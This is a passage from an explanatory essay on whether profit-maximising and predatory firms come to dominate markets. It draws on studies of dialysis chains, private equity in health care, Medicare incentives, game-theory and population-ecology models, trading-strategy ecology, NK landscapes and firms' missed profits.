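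These results support Eliason and colleagues, but two others weaken the case. When Erickson and colleagues used clinics in other areas for comparison, the gap in death rates shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant effect on deaths across all purchases combined, including those of one chain by another. This second result is less of a problem than it looks, because a sale between chains should change little if the harm comes from bringing a chain's methods to a clinic that didn't use them.

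The newest evidence is more mixed. Mahajan, Rubli and Garrido (2026), in *The Effects of Dialysis Firm Consolidation on Patient Health*, compared counties with and without mergers, using 856 mergers and data from 1991 to 2021. In the year of a merger, the death rate rose by 0.7 percentage points, or about 4%. They attribute this to disruption, because the merging firms closed clinics and patients missed an average of five sessions. But over the next five years, patients spent less time in intensive care and had fewer hospital stays. They think this happened because worse clinics closed and the remaining ones became more efficient. They value the fall in hospital stays at about $0.7 billion and the extra deaths at about $3.5 billion, so by their estimate the mergers did more harm than good.

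Eliason and colleagues followed clinics that stayed open under a new owner, whereas Mahajan and colleagues measured the health of everyone on dialysis in a county, including people whose clinic had closed. Both found that some patients died because of the purchases, but they disagree about whether care gets worse or better in the long run.

Studies also disagree about whether reduced competition harms patients. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* finds that mergers too small to require notification almost always escape enforcement, and that these mergers raise concentration and lower the quality of care. *Market consolidation and mortality in patients initiating hemodialysis* finds an 8% rise in the likelihood of death among 12,065 patients whose areas became much more concentrated, but no effect across all 186,158 patients in areas where a purchase took place.

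The industry rejects the charge that it gives poor care. DaVita (2026) says it has been a leader in clinical quality for more than 25 years, and the improvement in waste removal gives this some support. But in a newspaper column, Hiltzik (2019) noted that five DaVita executives had co-written one study of the company, using its internal data. A 2022 order from the US Federal Trade Commission limits DaVita's future acquisitions, and the commission reportedly opened an investigation into both companies in 2024, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal (2025).

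### Private equity in nursing homes and hospitals

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, and usually aim to sell them within several years. This gives them a strong reason to raise profits quickly.

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when private equity firms bought American nursing homes. The homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. Instead, the researchers used patients' distance from the homes, because people tend to choose a nearby home and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm is partly a matter of luck. They estimated that going to a private equity home raised a short-stay Medicare patient's risk of dying within 90 days by about 11%. Nurse staffing also fell. The mortality estimate applies to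 patients whose choice depended on distance and may not hold for others.

Competition may matter more for nursing homes than for dialysis. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* that nursing homes bought by private equity firms increased staffing in highly competitive markets and reduced it where there was little competition.

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar ones. Falls, infections and other harms to patients in the purchased hospitals rose by about 25% relative to the comparison group. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the purchased hospitals were also treating younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere.

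*Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan et al., 2025) compared hospitals bought by private equity firms with similar hospitals. Relative to the comparison group, the acquired hospitals cut salary spending by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care. Their emergency departments had about seven more deaths per 10,000 visits, an increase of 13%.

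Gao, Sevilir and Kim are less critical in *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*. They found that death rates were no worse after private equity bought a hospital than after other buyers did. This suggests that private equity may be no worse than other buyers, but it doesn't show that purchases are harmless.

### Cleaner restaurants

Private equity owners sometimes improve the businesses they buy. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2016) used Florida's health inspection records to study restaurant chains bought by private equity firms between 2002 and 2012. After a buyout, the restaurants became cleaner and safer. They also lowered their prices and were less likely to close, although they employed fewer people. The improvement was larger in restaurants the chain ran itself than in franchised ones, where the new owners had less control. This is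 good evidence that the new owners caused the improvement.

In restaurants, a single-minded pursuit of profit led owners to clean the kitchen. Their motives were presumably the same as in health care, but their customers were in a different position. Diners pay with their own money, can see a dirty table and can eat somewhere else next time, while dialysis patients usually send the bill to Medicare and stay with the same provider.

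### Why non-profits persist

Non-profits still run roughly half of America's hospitals and a smaller share of its nursing homes and dialysis clinics. Their survival may seem odd if profit-seeking owners earn more.

Non-profit clinics are harder to buy than for-profit ones because their board members can't keep the proceeds of a sale, and state officials often have to approve the deal. Sloan and colleagues found that a for-profit clinic's chance of being bought in a given year was about two percentage points higher than a non-profit's, a large gap given that the yearly chance was mostly below 6%. In Eliason and colleagues' data, about two-thirds of the independent clinics that chains later bought were for-profit, compared with about a third of those that stayed independent.

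Non-profits also need less money, because they pay no dividends and little tax, and some receive donations. When Medicare sets the price, a rival with lower costs can't undercut a non-profit the way rivals undercut and ruined the scrupulous supplement seller, so the non-profit survives as long as the fee covers its costs.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann suggested another reason in 1980. People who can't judge quality may prefer a provider whose owners wouldn't profit from cheating them. This only works if patients choose on that basis, which dialysis patients seldom do. Non-profit status doesn't guarantee altruism either, as Eliason and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Mark Duggan that found non-profit hospitals no more altruistic than for-profit ones.

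### What the payer's rules contributed

In 2011 Medicare replaced its separate drug payments with a single payment covering the dialysis session and the drugs. Each dose of EPO became an expense for clinics rather than a source of profit. The average monthly dose fell by 49% from its peak.

*The Effect of Bundled Payments on Provider Behavior and Patient Outcomes* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2022) estimates what this did to patients, using the fact that people who live at high altitude need less EPO. Clinics near sea level had been giving larger doses, so they had more to cut. In the paper's most cautious estimate, which follows the same patients over time, the average dose fell by 9.6% after the reform, and this fall reduced deaths by 4.2% and increased blood transfusions by 13%. Transfusions also treat anaemia, but the single payment didn't cover them, so clinics could save on EPO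 while Medicare paid hospitals for the transfusions.

Clinics cut doses most for the patients who benefited least from the drug. Most of this improvement came from the large for-profit chains, which had profited most from overdosing and stopped quickly when it was no longer profitable. An earlier study by Chertow and colleagues (2016) found no significant change in death rates after the reform, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

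The reform did not stop the purchases. A small operator's yearly chance of selling a clinic to a large chain rose from 3.2% in 2010 to 5.8% in 2011, then gradually fell. Sloan and colleagues suggest that small operators were worried about the new payments. The chains' drug discounts also remained valuable, because they now lowered the chains' costs. Erickson and colleagues found no sign that the purchases' effects on patients changed after 2011, and Mahajan and colleagues found that deaths rose at least as much in the year of a merger as they had before.

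In 2012, Medicare also began to cut payments to clinics with poor quality scores by up to 2%. Some clinics seem to have responded by getting rid of patients. *Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay* (Bertuzzi, Eliason and colleagues, 2023) found that patients who would lower a clinic's score were 14% to 72% more likely to move elsewhere, often in ways that suggest they had not chosen to. Another incentive, a reward for home dialysis, had no visible effect. In the regions Medicare randomly chose for the reward, the share of new patients who received home dialysis was only 0.12 percentage points higher than the 20.6% in comparison regions, according to J-PAL's *Changing Financial Incentives for Medicare Providers to Encourage Home Dialysis*.

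Chains can also earn more from payers who have to negotiate. Xia and colleagues found that private insurers paid an average of about $1,334 a session in areas with one large chain and $495 less in areas with none. Having two or more large chains made no clear difference to the price.

Medicare's drug payments explain the overuse of EPO well, and EPO supplied half of the extra profit that chains made from the clinics they bought. Medicare's flat fee has rewarded thin staffing both before and after 2011, which may be why purchases continued to harm patients after the drug profits had gone. But independent clinics took less advantage of the same rules, so the change of owner also contributed to the harm.

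## Do predators drive others out or live alongside them?

Large chains took over most of American dialysis, while financial advisers with a record of misconduct have remained a minority. Whether a predatory practice spreads to the whole market depends largely on how its earnings change as others copy it. On Alexander's lake, a farm gained $299 by polluting however many others already did, so nothing slowed the spread. More often, the gain shrinks as more people adopt the practice. The first pickpocket to work a railway station finds open bags everywhere, but once there are fifty, travellers hold on to their bags and the pickpockets get in each other's way. This is called frequency dependence, in which a strategy's success depends on how many others use it.

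### Hawks and doves

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price began the mathematical study of such contests in 1973. Their best-known model, the hawk-dove game, applies equally well to firms. Suppose two firms claim the same contract, worth $4 million. A hawk always sues. A dove shares the contract with another dove but gives it up if the other firm sues. The loser of a court case pays $10 million.

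When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining $4 million or losing $10 million, so each loses $3 million on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets the full $4 million and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get $2 million each. If a share p of all firms are hawks, the average earnings in millions are

hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p

dove: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

| Share of hawks | Hawk earns | Dove earns |
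|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 40% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 60% | −$0.2 million | $0.8 million |

Hawks multiply when they are rare and decline when they are common, so the population settles at 40% hawks. Every firm then earns $1.2 million per contest, compared with $2 million if there were no hawks. A researcher comparing the two types' profits at this point would find no difference, even though the hawks had cut every firm's earnings by 40%.

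The result would be the same if every firm went to court 40% of the time, so a stable level of predation does not prove that some firms are honest.

Hawks take over if losing in court costs less than the contract is worth. If losing costs only $3 million, two hawks who fight average $0.5 million each, while a dove who meets a hawk gets nothing. Every firm then becomes a hawk and earns a quarter of what it would earn if all firms were doves. Hawks also take over if they can recognise each other and split the contract peacefully, because they then avoid court losses and still take the whole contract from doves.

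### Predators that run out of prey

The hawk-dove game follows only the shares of the two types. The Lotka-Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, follow their numbers. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two numbers change. For example, the prey could be small brands that sell online, and the predators could be counterfeiters who copy their products. The term ax is the brands' growth when nobody copies them, and bxy is the number that counterfeiters put out of business. It contains both x and y because losses depend on how often brands and counterfeiters meet. The term cxy is the growth in counterfeiters from copying the brands' products, and dy is the number of counterfeiters that close or get caught.

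The two populations balance when there are d/c brands and a/b counterfeiters. Suppose brands grow by 20% a year when nobody copies them (a = 0.2), and half the counterfeiters close each year when they have nothing to copy (d = 0.5). If b is 0.002 and c is 0.0005, the balance is 1,000 brands and 100 counterfeiters. If the populations start slightly away from these numbers, they rise and fall around them in a cycle of about 20 years. When brands are plentiful, they attract counterfeiters, who reduce the number of brands. Many counterfeiters then fail, and the brands recover.

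Changing the terms has some unexpected effects. If a government helps brands grow by 30% a year instead of 20%, the balance shifts from 100 counterfeiters to 150, while the number of brands stays at 1,000. If the police shut down counterfeiters faster, raising d from 0.5 to 0.6, the number of brands rises to 1,200 and the number of counterfeiters stays at 100. If better tools double both the damage each counterfeiter does and the growth it gets from each brand, the balance falls to 500 brands and 50 counterfeiters, so in this model more capable predators become scarcer instead of taking over.

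In the equations neither population ever reaches zero, but in reality either can. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause put single-celled predators in a test tube with their prey. The predators ate all the prey and then starved.

The comparison with animals also fails in several ways. Firms can switch roles, which animals can't. A counterfeiter can launch its own brand, and a struggling brand can turn to counterfeiting. A firm can also buy its prey and keep serving the same customers, as the dialysis chains did with patients. It can lobby for weaker laws, which would lower d in the equations. And a firm with income from another business can survive when its prey runs out.

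The most important difference is that the equations assume predation reduces the number of prey. This is reasonable if the prey are other firms, some of which must survive for the predators to have anything to take. But hotel guests who overlook hidden fees don't disappear after one bad bill, and new ones arrive every year. When the prey are customers or workers, all the firms in the market can be predators at once.

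### Traders as species

Financial markets are a convenient place to test these ideas, because a trading strategy is easy to write down and the money behind it can grow or shrink like a population. In *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (2002), J. Doyne Farmer, a researcher who had previously worked as a trader, assumed that buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down, in proportion to the size of the order. He then worked out what one strategy gains from the presence of another:

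B's gain from A = k × (correlation between B's position today and A's tomorrow − correlation between their positions today)

Here k is larger when A and B both trade on a larger scale. B gains by anticipating A, because A's purchases raise the price of what B already owns. B loses by making the same trades as A at the same time, because their orders move the price against both. B is preying on A if B gains from A while A loses from B, and they compete if both lose. Farmer was surprised to find that both can also gain.

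By the same formula, a strategy always competes with itself, because its rate of return falls in a straight line as more money follows it. Suppose a strategy returns 10% on a very small sum and loses a tenth of a percentage point for each extra $1 million. With $50 million it returns 5%, or $2.5 million, which is the most it can make. With $100 million it makes nothing. A trader who reinvests every dollar eventually reaches that point, while a lone profit maximiser stops at $50 million and leaves half the opportunity unused. Ten maximisers acting separately would invest about $91 million in total and make only about $0.8 million. Like the cement works, they would all earn more if they held back.

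When traders reinvest their profits, Farmer's equations take the Lotka-Volterra form, with capital in place of animals. In his model, a trend follower, who buys when prices have been rising, can profit in a market full of simple value investors, who buy shares that look cheap. But she loses money in a market already full of trend followers using the same rule. Speculators also need a supply of money from outside. In Farmer's analogy, speculators are animals and the plants are people who trade for other reasons, such as selling shares to pay for something.

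In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) simulated a market with one share and one bond. They replaced the simple rule for prices with a price that moved each day to the level where demand for the share matched supply. Value investors estimated the share's worth from its dividends, and trend followers traded on its latest price movement. Noise traders, who represented non-professionals, bought and sold largely at random.

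The researchers fixed how much money each strategy had, measured its returns, and repeated this for many mixes. Value investors and trend followers both earned less as their own share of the money grew. All three strategies earned the same, about 2% a year, when noise traders had about 43% of the money, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%.

The table shows how each strategy's returns respond, near this balance, when another strategy gains money. Larger numbers mean stronger effects.

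| Effect on the returns of | More money in noise trading | More money in value investing | More money in trend following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89 | +0.89 | +0.82 |
| Value investors | +26.6 | −10.6 | +22.4 |
| Trend followers | +11.1 | +15.2 | −19.3 |

When a strategy grows, it harms itself and helps both of the others. Scholl and colleagues' explanation is that a strategy that grows beyond its balanced share distorts prices in ways the others can exploit. But when value investors had 55% of the money, trend followers became their predators without changing strategy. Adding trend followers lowered value investors' returns, while adding value investors raised trend followers' returns.

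The researchers then let the strategies reinvest. From most starting points, the market moved towards the balance on average, but from some mixes dominated by noise traders it moved towards losing a strategy. Luck mattered more than this average tendency, and after 200 simulated years the strategies' shares were often more than 20% away from the balance. Prices became most unstable when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were rich.

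Scholl and colleagues found that returns depended so heavily on the mix of strategies that the simple Lotka-Volterra equations described their market poorly. The three strategies in their model can't learn, and none involves deception. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) cites several empirical studies in which trend followers and value investors coexist in real markets. Direct evidence on who profits from whom is scarce because researchers rarely know who was on each side of a trade.

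### When specialists beat generalists

Competitors can also coexist because they depend on different resources. In *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968), the ecologist Richard Levins studied when a species does better by specialising in one set of conditions than by coping moderately well with several.

One shop sells only ice cream, and a second sells both ice cream and soup. In a warm year the ice cream shop's capital grows by 50%, and in a cold year it shrinks by 35%. The second shop's capital grows by 5% whatever the weather. If warm and cold years are equally common, the ice cream shop has the higher average yearly growth, at 7.5%. But after one warm year and one cold year, it has 1.50 × 0.65 = 97.5% of its starting capital, while the second shop has about 110%. The ice cream shop grows faster in the long run only if more than about 57% of years are warm.

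The pattern of change also matters. If the same weather came as alternating warm and cold days, the ice cream shop would grow by about 7.5% every year and overtake its rival. Ecologists call this pattern the "grain" of the environment.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied these ideas to organisations in 1977. They argued that stable conditions favour specialists and uncertain ones favour generalists, according to AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations*, and they noted that organisations, unlike species, can learn and expand into new territory. Their 1983 paper added grain, which is how long conditions last before they change, as AcaWiki's *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations* describes. Like a specialist, a firm that has cut everything that doesn't add to this year's profit may beat its rivals while conditions suit it and then fail when they change.

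The sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed an explanation for how small specialists survive beside large firms. Large firms compete for the middle of the market, where most customers are and where size lowers costs. The winners can't cheaply serve all the customers that the losers leave behind, so small firms serve the rest. This implies that specialists should do better as the large firms become fewer and bigger. *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) lists supporting studies of newspapers, wine, cars, computer chips, medical scanners and banks.

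American brewing is the best-known example. The number of brewing firms had fallen to 43 by 1983, and big companies seemed to be keeping small ones out. By mid-2000 there were more than 1,400 breweries, and almost all the newcomers were small and cared about craftsmanship and taste. Some of the large brewers' own speciality beers were as good as the small breweries' beers and more consistent. But as Cherian George (2002) explains in an account of Carroll's work with Anand Swaminathan, many drinkers wanted beer from a small independent producer that stood for something besides profit. Large brewers sometimes hid their ownership of speciality labels, and the small brewers tried to expose it. In Hong Kong, where people remembered home brewing as unreliable and unhygienic, being small and traditional had no such appeal.

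The economist Victor Tremblay objected in 1993 that small breweries didn't really compete with large ones. Their ales cost about twice as much as Budweiser, and he doubted that a 5% rise in Budweiser's price would make anyone switch. Later evidence suggests that the two markets are connected. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, José Azar and Xabier Barriola studied sales at 1,088 grocery stores after the second- and third-largest American brewers combined their operations in 2008. The typical rise in concentration that resulted was associated with about 12% more craft brewers in a market and a 1.35% increase in the price of mass-produced beer.

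A refuge may protect many firms without giving them much of the market. America had 9,578 craft breweries in 2025, according to the Brewers Association's *Annual Report Includes Release of 2025 Production Data* (2026). They made only 13.4% of the country's beer by volume, according to the corrected figures in New School Beer's *Major Revisions to the Brewers Association's 2025 Industry Production Report* (2026). That year 300 breweries opened and 481 closed, though craft production fell by less than total beer production.

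### Cyclic competition

Sometimes no strategy can win for good, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Male side-blotched lizards in California show this pattern. Aggressive males take territory from males that guard their mates, guarding males keep out sneaky ones, and sneaky males get past the aggressive ones, whose territories are too large to watch.

Trust in business can follow a similar cycle. Suppose traders meet in pairs to exchange goods. Trusting traders accept whatever arrives, cheats send rubbish, and checkers spend $1 inspecting the goods first. The table shows what the trader on the left earns from each deal.

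| | Meets a trusting trader | Meets a cheat | Meets a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting trader | $3 | −$3 | $3 |
| Cheat | $5 | −$2 | $0 |
| Checker | $2 | −$1 | $2 |

When everyone is trusting, a lone cheat earns $5 a deal instead of $3, so cheating spreads. Among cheats, who lose $2 a deal, a checker loses only $1, so checking spreads. Among checkers, a trader who skips the inspection earns $3 instead of $2, so trust returns. When each type makes up a third of traders, everyone earns $1. If each type grows according to how far its earnings exceed the average, the shares circle around this mix forever.

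The cycle can end by chance when one of the types is rare. If the last cheats leave, the market ends up full of trusting traders who earn $3 a deal. If the last checkers leave, cheats displace the trusting traders and everyone loses $2 a deal.

Scholl and colleagues found a cycle of this kind in their simulated market when trend followers had 80% of the money. Value investors exploited noise traders, trend followers exploited value investors, and noise traders profited from the price swings that trend followers caused.

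### Conditions for a takeover

Predators are more likely to take over when their prey cannot leave or learn. In the hawk-dove game, a dove that backs down loses nothing. If backing down cost it $1 million, the population would settle at 50% hawks instead of 40%. At $3 million, backing down would cost a dove as much as fighting costs a hawk, and hawks would take over completely. Many dialysis patients were close to this position because switching clinics was hard.

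Returns to scale can reverse the usual pattern, so that predators do better as they become more common. Suppose that honest firms grow by 8% a year, while predators grow by 4% plus a tenth of a percentage point for each percent of the market they hold. With 30% of the market, predators grow by 7% and lose market share. With 50%, they grow by 9% and go on to take the rest. The dialysis chains' bulk discounts on drugs gave them this sort of advantage. Trading strategies mostly do worse as they grow, because large orders move prices against the trader.

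Conditions must also stay the same for long enough for a predator to take over. Scholl and colleagues calculate that investors would need about 400 years of results to be reasonably sure that a strategy's return, relative to its risk, was 20% better than the American stock market's. Few strategies keep their advantage that long, so money often flows to the wrong ones.

Finally, predators can take over a whole market only if their competitors have no refuge. Small brewers found one among drinkers who distrusted large companies, and non-profit hospitals have one in laws that make them hard to buy. Predators can have refuges too, since financial advisers with a record of misconduct can keep working for clients who never look it up.

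## Do limited reasoning and a complex environment hold maximisers back?

In most of the models so far, a firm picks its most profitable action straight away. A real café owner has too many options to do that. If she faces 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open on Sundays or roast her own beans, she can combine them in over a million ways, and trying one combination a week would take about 20,000 years. Bounded rationality (decision-making limited by information, time and computing power) might therefore keep profit maximisers much rarer or weaker than the market selection argument assumes.

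### The cost of finding the best action

The American economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people "satisfice". They decide what would be good enough, take the first option that meets this standard, and adjust the standard if good options prove easier or harder to find than expected.

A perfect maximiser who had to pay for her search would do something similar. Suppose the café owner is looking for a supplier. Each one could be worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to her, with every amount equally likely, and trying one out costs $200. If the best supplier she has found is worth R dollars, one more trial gains her an average of

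(10,000 − R)² / 20,000

This equals the $200 cost when R is 8,000, so she should take the first supplier worth at least $8,000. If a trial cost only $50, she should wait for one worth at least $9,000. But to work this out, she has to know how good suppliers tend to be. Simon's satisficer learns that from experience, and if she has met only bad suppliers, she may accept too little for years.

A crude rule can do well in investing. The standard method for building a portfolio, published by Harry Markowitz in 1952, estimates how each asset's returns behave and calculates the best balance of return and risk. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 models, including improved versions of this method, with splitting the money equally. Across seven datasets, none consistently beat the equal split, because the gain from optimising was smaller than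 the loss from errors in the estimates.

These errors are large because returns are so variable. If a fund's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, an estimate of its average yearly return from ten years of records has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. A fund that really earns 8% a year could easily appear to earn 3% or 13%. Reducing the error to one point would take 300 years of records. An optimiser that treats the estimates as exact puts too much money into funds that were merely lucky. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split of 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50 (cited in Yuan and Zhou, 2024, *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*).

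Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the popular version of this story, in which the simple rule wins until the year 2500, oversimplifies the research behind it. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that an equal split is the best possible choice when assets' returns move together in a particular way, and suggests that many real markets come close to meeting this condition. But the equal split falls behind when a few giant companies make up a growing share of the market. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026), in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, tested a strategy that uses forecasts of such changes to shift money between an equal split and the market as a whole. On data from 1995 to 2024, it earned more than either, even after trading costs.

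The difficulty of finding the best action mostly affects how a firm pursues profit, rather than whether it does. A firm that cares only about money can use a rule of thumb when that earns more than an elaborate calculation.

### Local peaks

A firm that changes one thing at a time and keeps whatever raises profit can get stuck, like Alchian's grasshopper on its own rock. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows when this happens. N is the number of yes-or-no decisions, and K is the number of other decisions that affect the value of each one. If K is 0, the decisions are independent, and a firm that gets each of them right in turn will reach the best combination. As K rises, the "landscape" of possible combinations becomes rugged, with many local peaks, which are combinations that no single change can improve.

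Suppose a café sells cheap coffee, and its owner is considering buying better beans, training her baristas and raising prices. Better beans pay off only if the baristas are trained, training pays off only if prices are higher, and higher prices pay off only if the beans are better. Here N is 3 and K is 1. Each decision brings in $2,000 a month if she doesn't make the change, $3,000 if she makes it along with the change it depends on, and nothing if she makes it without that change.

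| Changes made | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| None | $6,000 |
| Any one | $4,000 |
| Any two | $5,000 |
| All three | $9,000 |

An owner who makes one change at a time and keeps only the improvements will stay at $6,000 forever, but one who happened to start with two of the changes would soon make the third and reach $9,000. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, applied Kauffman's model to organisations and likewise found that when a landscape has several peaks, an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect on what it becomes.

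A local peak can still be fairly good. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes a landscape with N = 16 and K = 5, in which 296 of the 65,536 combinations are peaks. The average local peak is worth 81% of the best combination, while the average combination is worth 60%. A firm that climbed to an average peak would get just over half of the possible improvement over a random choice.

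Some single-mindedness helps on rugged landscapes. In Winter, Cattani and Dorsch's *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, simulated firms move across a map on which height represents profit. At each step they weigh the slope around them against a direction they have preferred from the start, much as chip makers have long assumed that smaller circuits are better. On rugged maps, firms that gave the two equal weight did best. On smoother maps, firms did better by following the slope. Firms that gave 80% of the weight to their preferred direction often crossed the high ground and went down the other side.

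The obsessive firms in these simulations are obsessed with a direction, which a firm needn't have chosen for profit. A brewer who cares about craftsmanship might therefore reach a profitable position that a brewer guided only by this month's takings would never find.

Local peaks are less of an obstacle to a firm that can plan or copy. An owner who understood the table above would make all three changes together, and her competitors could then copy her. Even a careless competitor who copied only two changes would be one change away from $9,000.

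Short-sighted improvement can also favour predation. A hotel can raise its profit immediately by adding a hidden fee, without changing anything else. Building a reputation for honesty may take years of lower profit. If so, a hotel that only makes changes that raise profit immediately won't build one, even if honesty would earn it more in the long run.

### Slack

Suppose the café owner can make only one change every six months. Compared with changing nothing, she loses $2,000 a month for the first six months and $1,000 a month for the next six, or $18,000 in all. After the third change she gains $3,000 a month, so she recovers her losses in another six months. If she needs the whole $6,000 a month to pay her loan and living costs, she can't get through that first year without $18,000 of slack, meaning resources beyond what immediate survival requires.

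Alexander (2020) makes this argument in *Studies On Slack* with imaginary animals that could evolve eyes only in three stages. Each stage raises an animal's food needs by 1%, and none is useful until all three are in place. Under perfectly intense competition, an animal with the first part always loses to its eyeless neighbours, so eyes never evolve. With no competition at all, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes wouldn't spread. Alexander concludes that an intermediate level of competition gives the best results.

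Alexander's real examples include Japanese carmakers, which developed better production methods behind high tariffs and then beat American companies in the American market. He also points to two research labs that belonged to near-monopolies: Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, and Xerox's research centre, which invented the modern personal computer. But Xerox wasn't the first company to sell a personal computer, which Alexander takes as a sign that monopolies can stagnate.

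Without slack, a market may eliminate the firms that would have done best. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated firms searching an NK landscape while selection removed those with the lowest current performance. Some of the removed firms would have overtaken the survivors. Selection made fewer errors among firms whose search methods gave steadier results. A market can therefore fill with steady firms even if erratic ones would have ended up more profitable.

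One of Alexander's readers objected that slack helps only if people want to do something worthwhile with it, since a selfish researcher with a secure job will play video games and a selfish monopolist will buy a yacht. Predators can use slack too. The firms that won price wars needed enough money to outlast their rivals, and Alexander himself describes monopolies as predators that exploit their competitors' lack of slack. For example, someone who wants to challenge a bad aircraft manufacturer has to pay for years of factory building before selling a single aircraft.

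### Rivals who keep adapting

Even if a firm knows today's landscape perfectly, its rivals may change it tomorrow. For example, a large supermarket might want to hold its sale on the same weekend as a small rival's to draw attention away from it, while the rival wants a weekend to itself. Whenever one learns when the other usually holds its sales, the other has a reason to change the timing.

The physicist Tobias Galla and J. Doyne Farmer studied such situations in *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games* (2013). They simulated pairs of players who had many possible moves and gradually learned to favour those that had brought high payoffs. They drew the payoffs at random so that their results would apply to complicated games in general. If the players forgot the past quickly, they settled into stable behaviour. If they had long memories and one player's gain was usually the other's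 loss, their strategies often cycled or changed chaotically. In the chaotic cases, quiet periods alternated with bursts of rapid change, as they do in financial markets.

In a game like this, a firm can't find the best strategy once and then rely on it. But it can still earn more than its rivals if it predicts them slightly better than they predict it.

In *Axelrod Meets Cournot*, Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002) show that maximisers can do well among imperfect rivals. They simulated a market like that of the two cement works, in which each firm sets its output by a simple rule based on its rival's previous output. They paired each of 19,702 rules with every other. The most successful rule was close to choosing the output that would have been most profitable against the rival's previous output. It earned 88% of what a firm could have made by using the best rule against each rival.

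Dixon and colleagues then let the more profitable of 1,176 rules spread while the rest declined. With little or no random switching between rules, a different rule took over, which produced almost exactly what its rival had produced last time. This rule did badly at first because it copied many foolish rivals, but once they had disappeared, it mostly met copies of itself, and each pair shared nearly the full monopoly profit. When many firms kept switching at random, near-maximisers were again the most common type. At one level of switching in between, three rules rose and fell in an endless cycle.

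So maximisers did best among varied and often foolish rivals, the kind we would expect bounded rationality to produce. After selection had removed the foolish ones, the maximisers lost to firms that colluded, which was worse for customers.

### What selection for profit produces

Selecting for an outcome need not produce anything that aims at it. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and sex, not a wish to maximise their number of descendants. In an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one writer argues that selection for profit likewise tends to produce firms that pursue things correlated with profit rather than profit itself. For example, many companies set prices by adding a customary mark-up to their costs instead of using the textbook method of working out how customers would respond to each price.

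A customary mark-up can have the same effect as maximising, though. If a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by e%, the most profitable price is

cost × e / (e − 1)

When e is 3, the best mark-up is 50%. A shop that has always added 50% will earn as much as one that calculates the best mark-up. But if customers become more sensitive to price and e rises to 5, the best mark-up falls to 25%, and the shop that still adds 50% will overcharge and earn less.

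The essay points out, as Alchian did, that firms can survive on very little profit. Between 1945 and 2000, the world's airlines made total net profits of $36 billion, or 0.8% of their revenue, and they lost $49 billion in the following decade. These figures are weak evidence that airlines don't maximise, because fierce competition between maximisers would also leave very low profits. The essay's better argument is that markets reward whatever people will pay for. A brewer can profit from being independent in a town where drinkers distrust large companies, so the behaviour that selection favours depends partly on what customers value.

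People inside a firm may also be maximising something other than its profit. In *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall described managers at several large American corporations who rose by pleasing their bosses and moving on before they could be blamed for their mistakes. A plant manager could put off maintenance, report higher profits, win a promotion and leave the worn-out machines to his successor. Such managers are single-minded maximisers of their own promotion. They may be as willing as any profit maximiser to harm customers and workers, and they also harm shareholders.

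Competition between companies should limit this, since companies that reward good work will tend to outdo those that reward flattery. Alexander gives the example of the American retailer Sears, where chief executive Eddie Lampert made departments trade with each other like rival businesses. According to the account Alexander cites, this contributed heavily to the company's collapse. But a large company with ample spare resources can tolerate a lot of office politics before a competitor overtakes it.

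### Money left on the table

Real firms often miss profits that seem easy to find. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge almost the same prices in all their branches, although customers are much more sensitive to price in some places than in others. They estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million a year in profit.

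Some of this may be deliberate. Customers might resent paying more than people in the next town, and a chain that visibly commits to one price everywhere may face gentler competition, like the breweries whose managers were less keen on sales. Retail managers told researchers that it is hard to estimate how customers at each branch would respond to different prices.

Such explanations are less plausible for electricity auctions in Texas, because economists can work out what each power plant costs to run. From August 2001, generating companies could bid to supply more or less power whenever demand differed from the previous day's plan. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2017) compared the bids of 12 companies with the most profitable bids they could have made.

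| Company | Share of the available profit it earned |
|---|---|
| Reliant | 79% |
| City of Bryan | 45% |
| TXU | 39% |
| Calpine | 37% |
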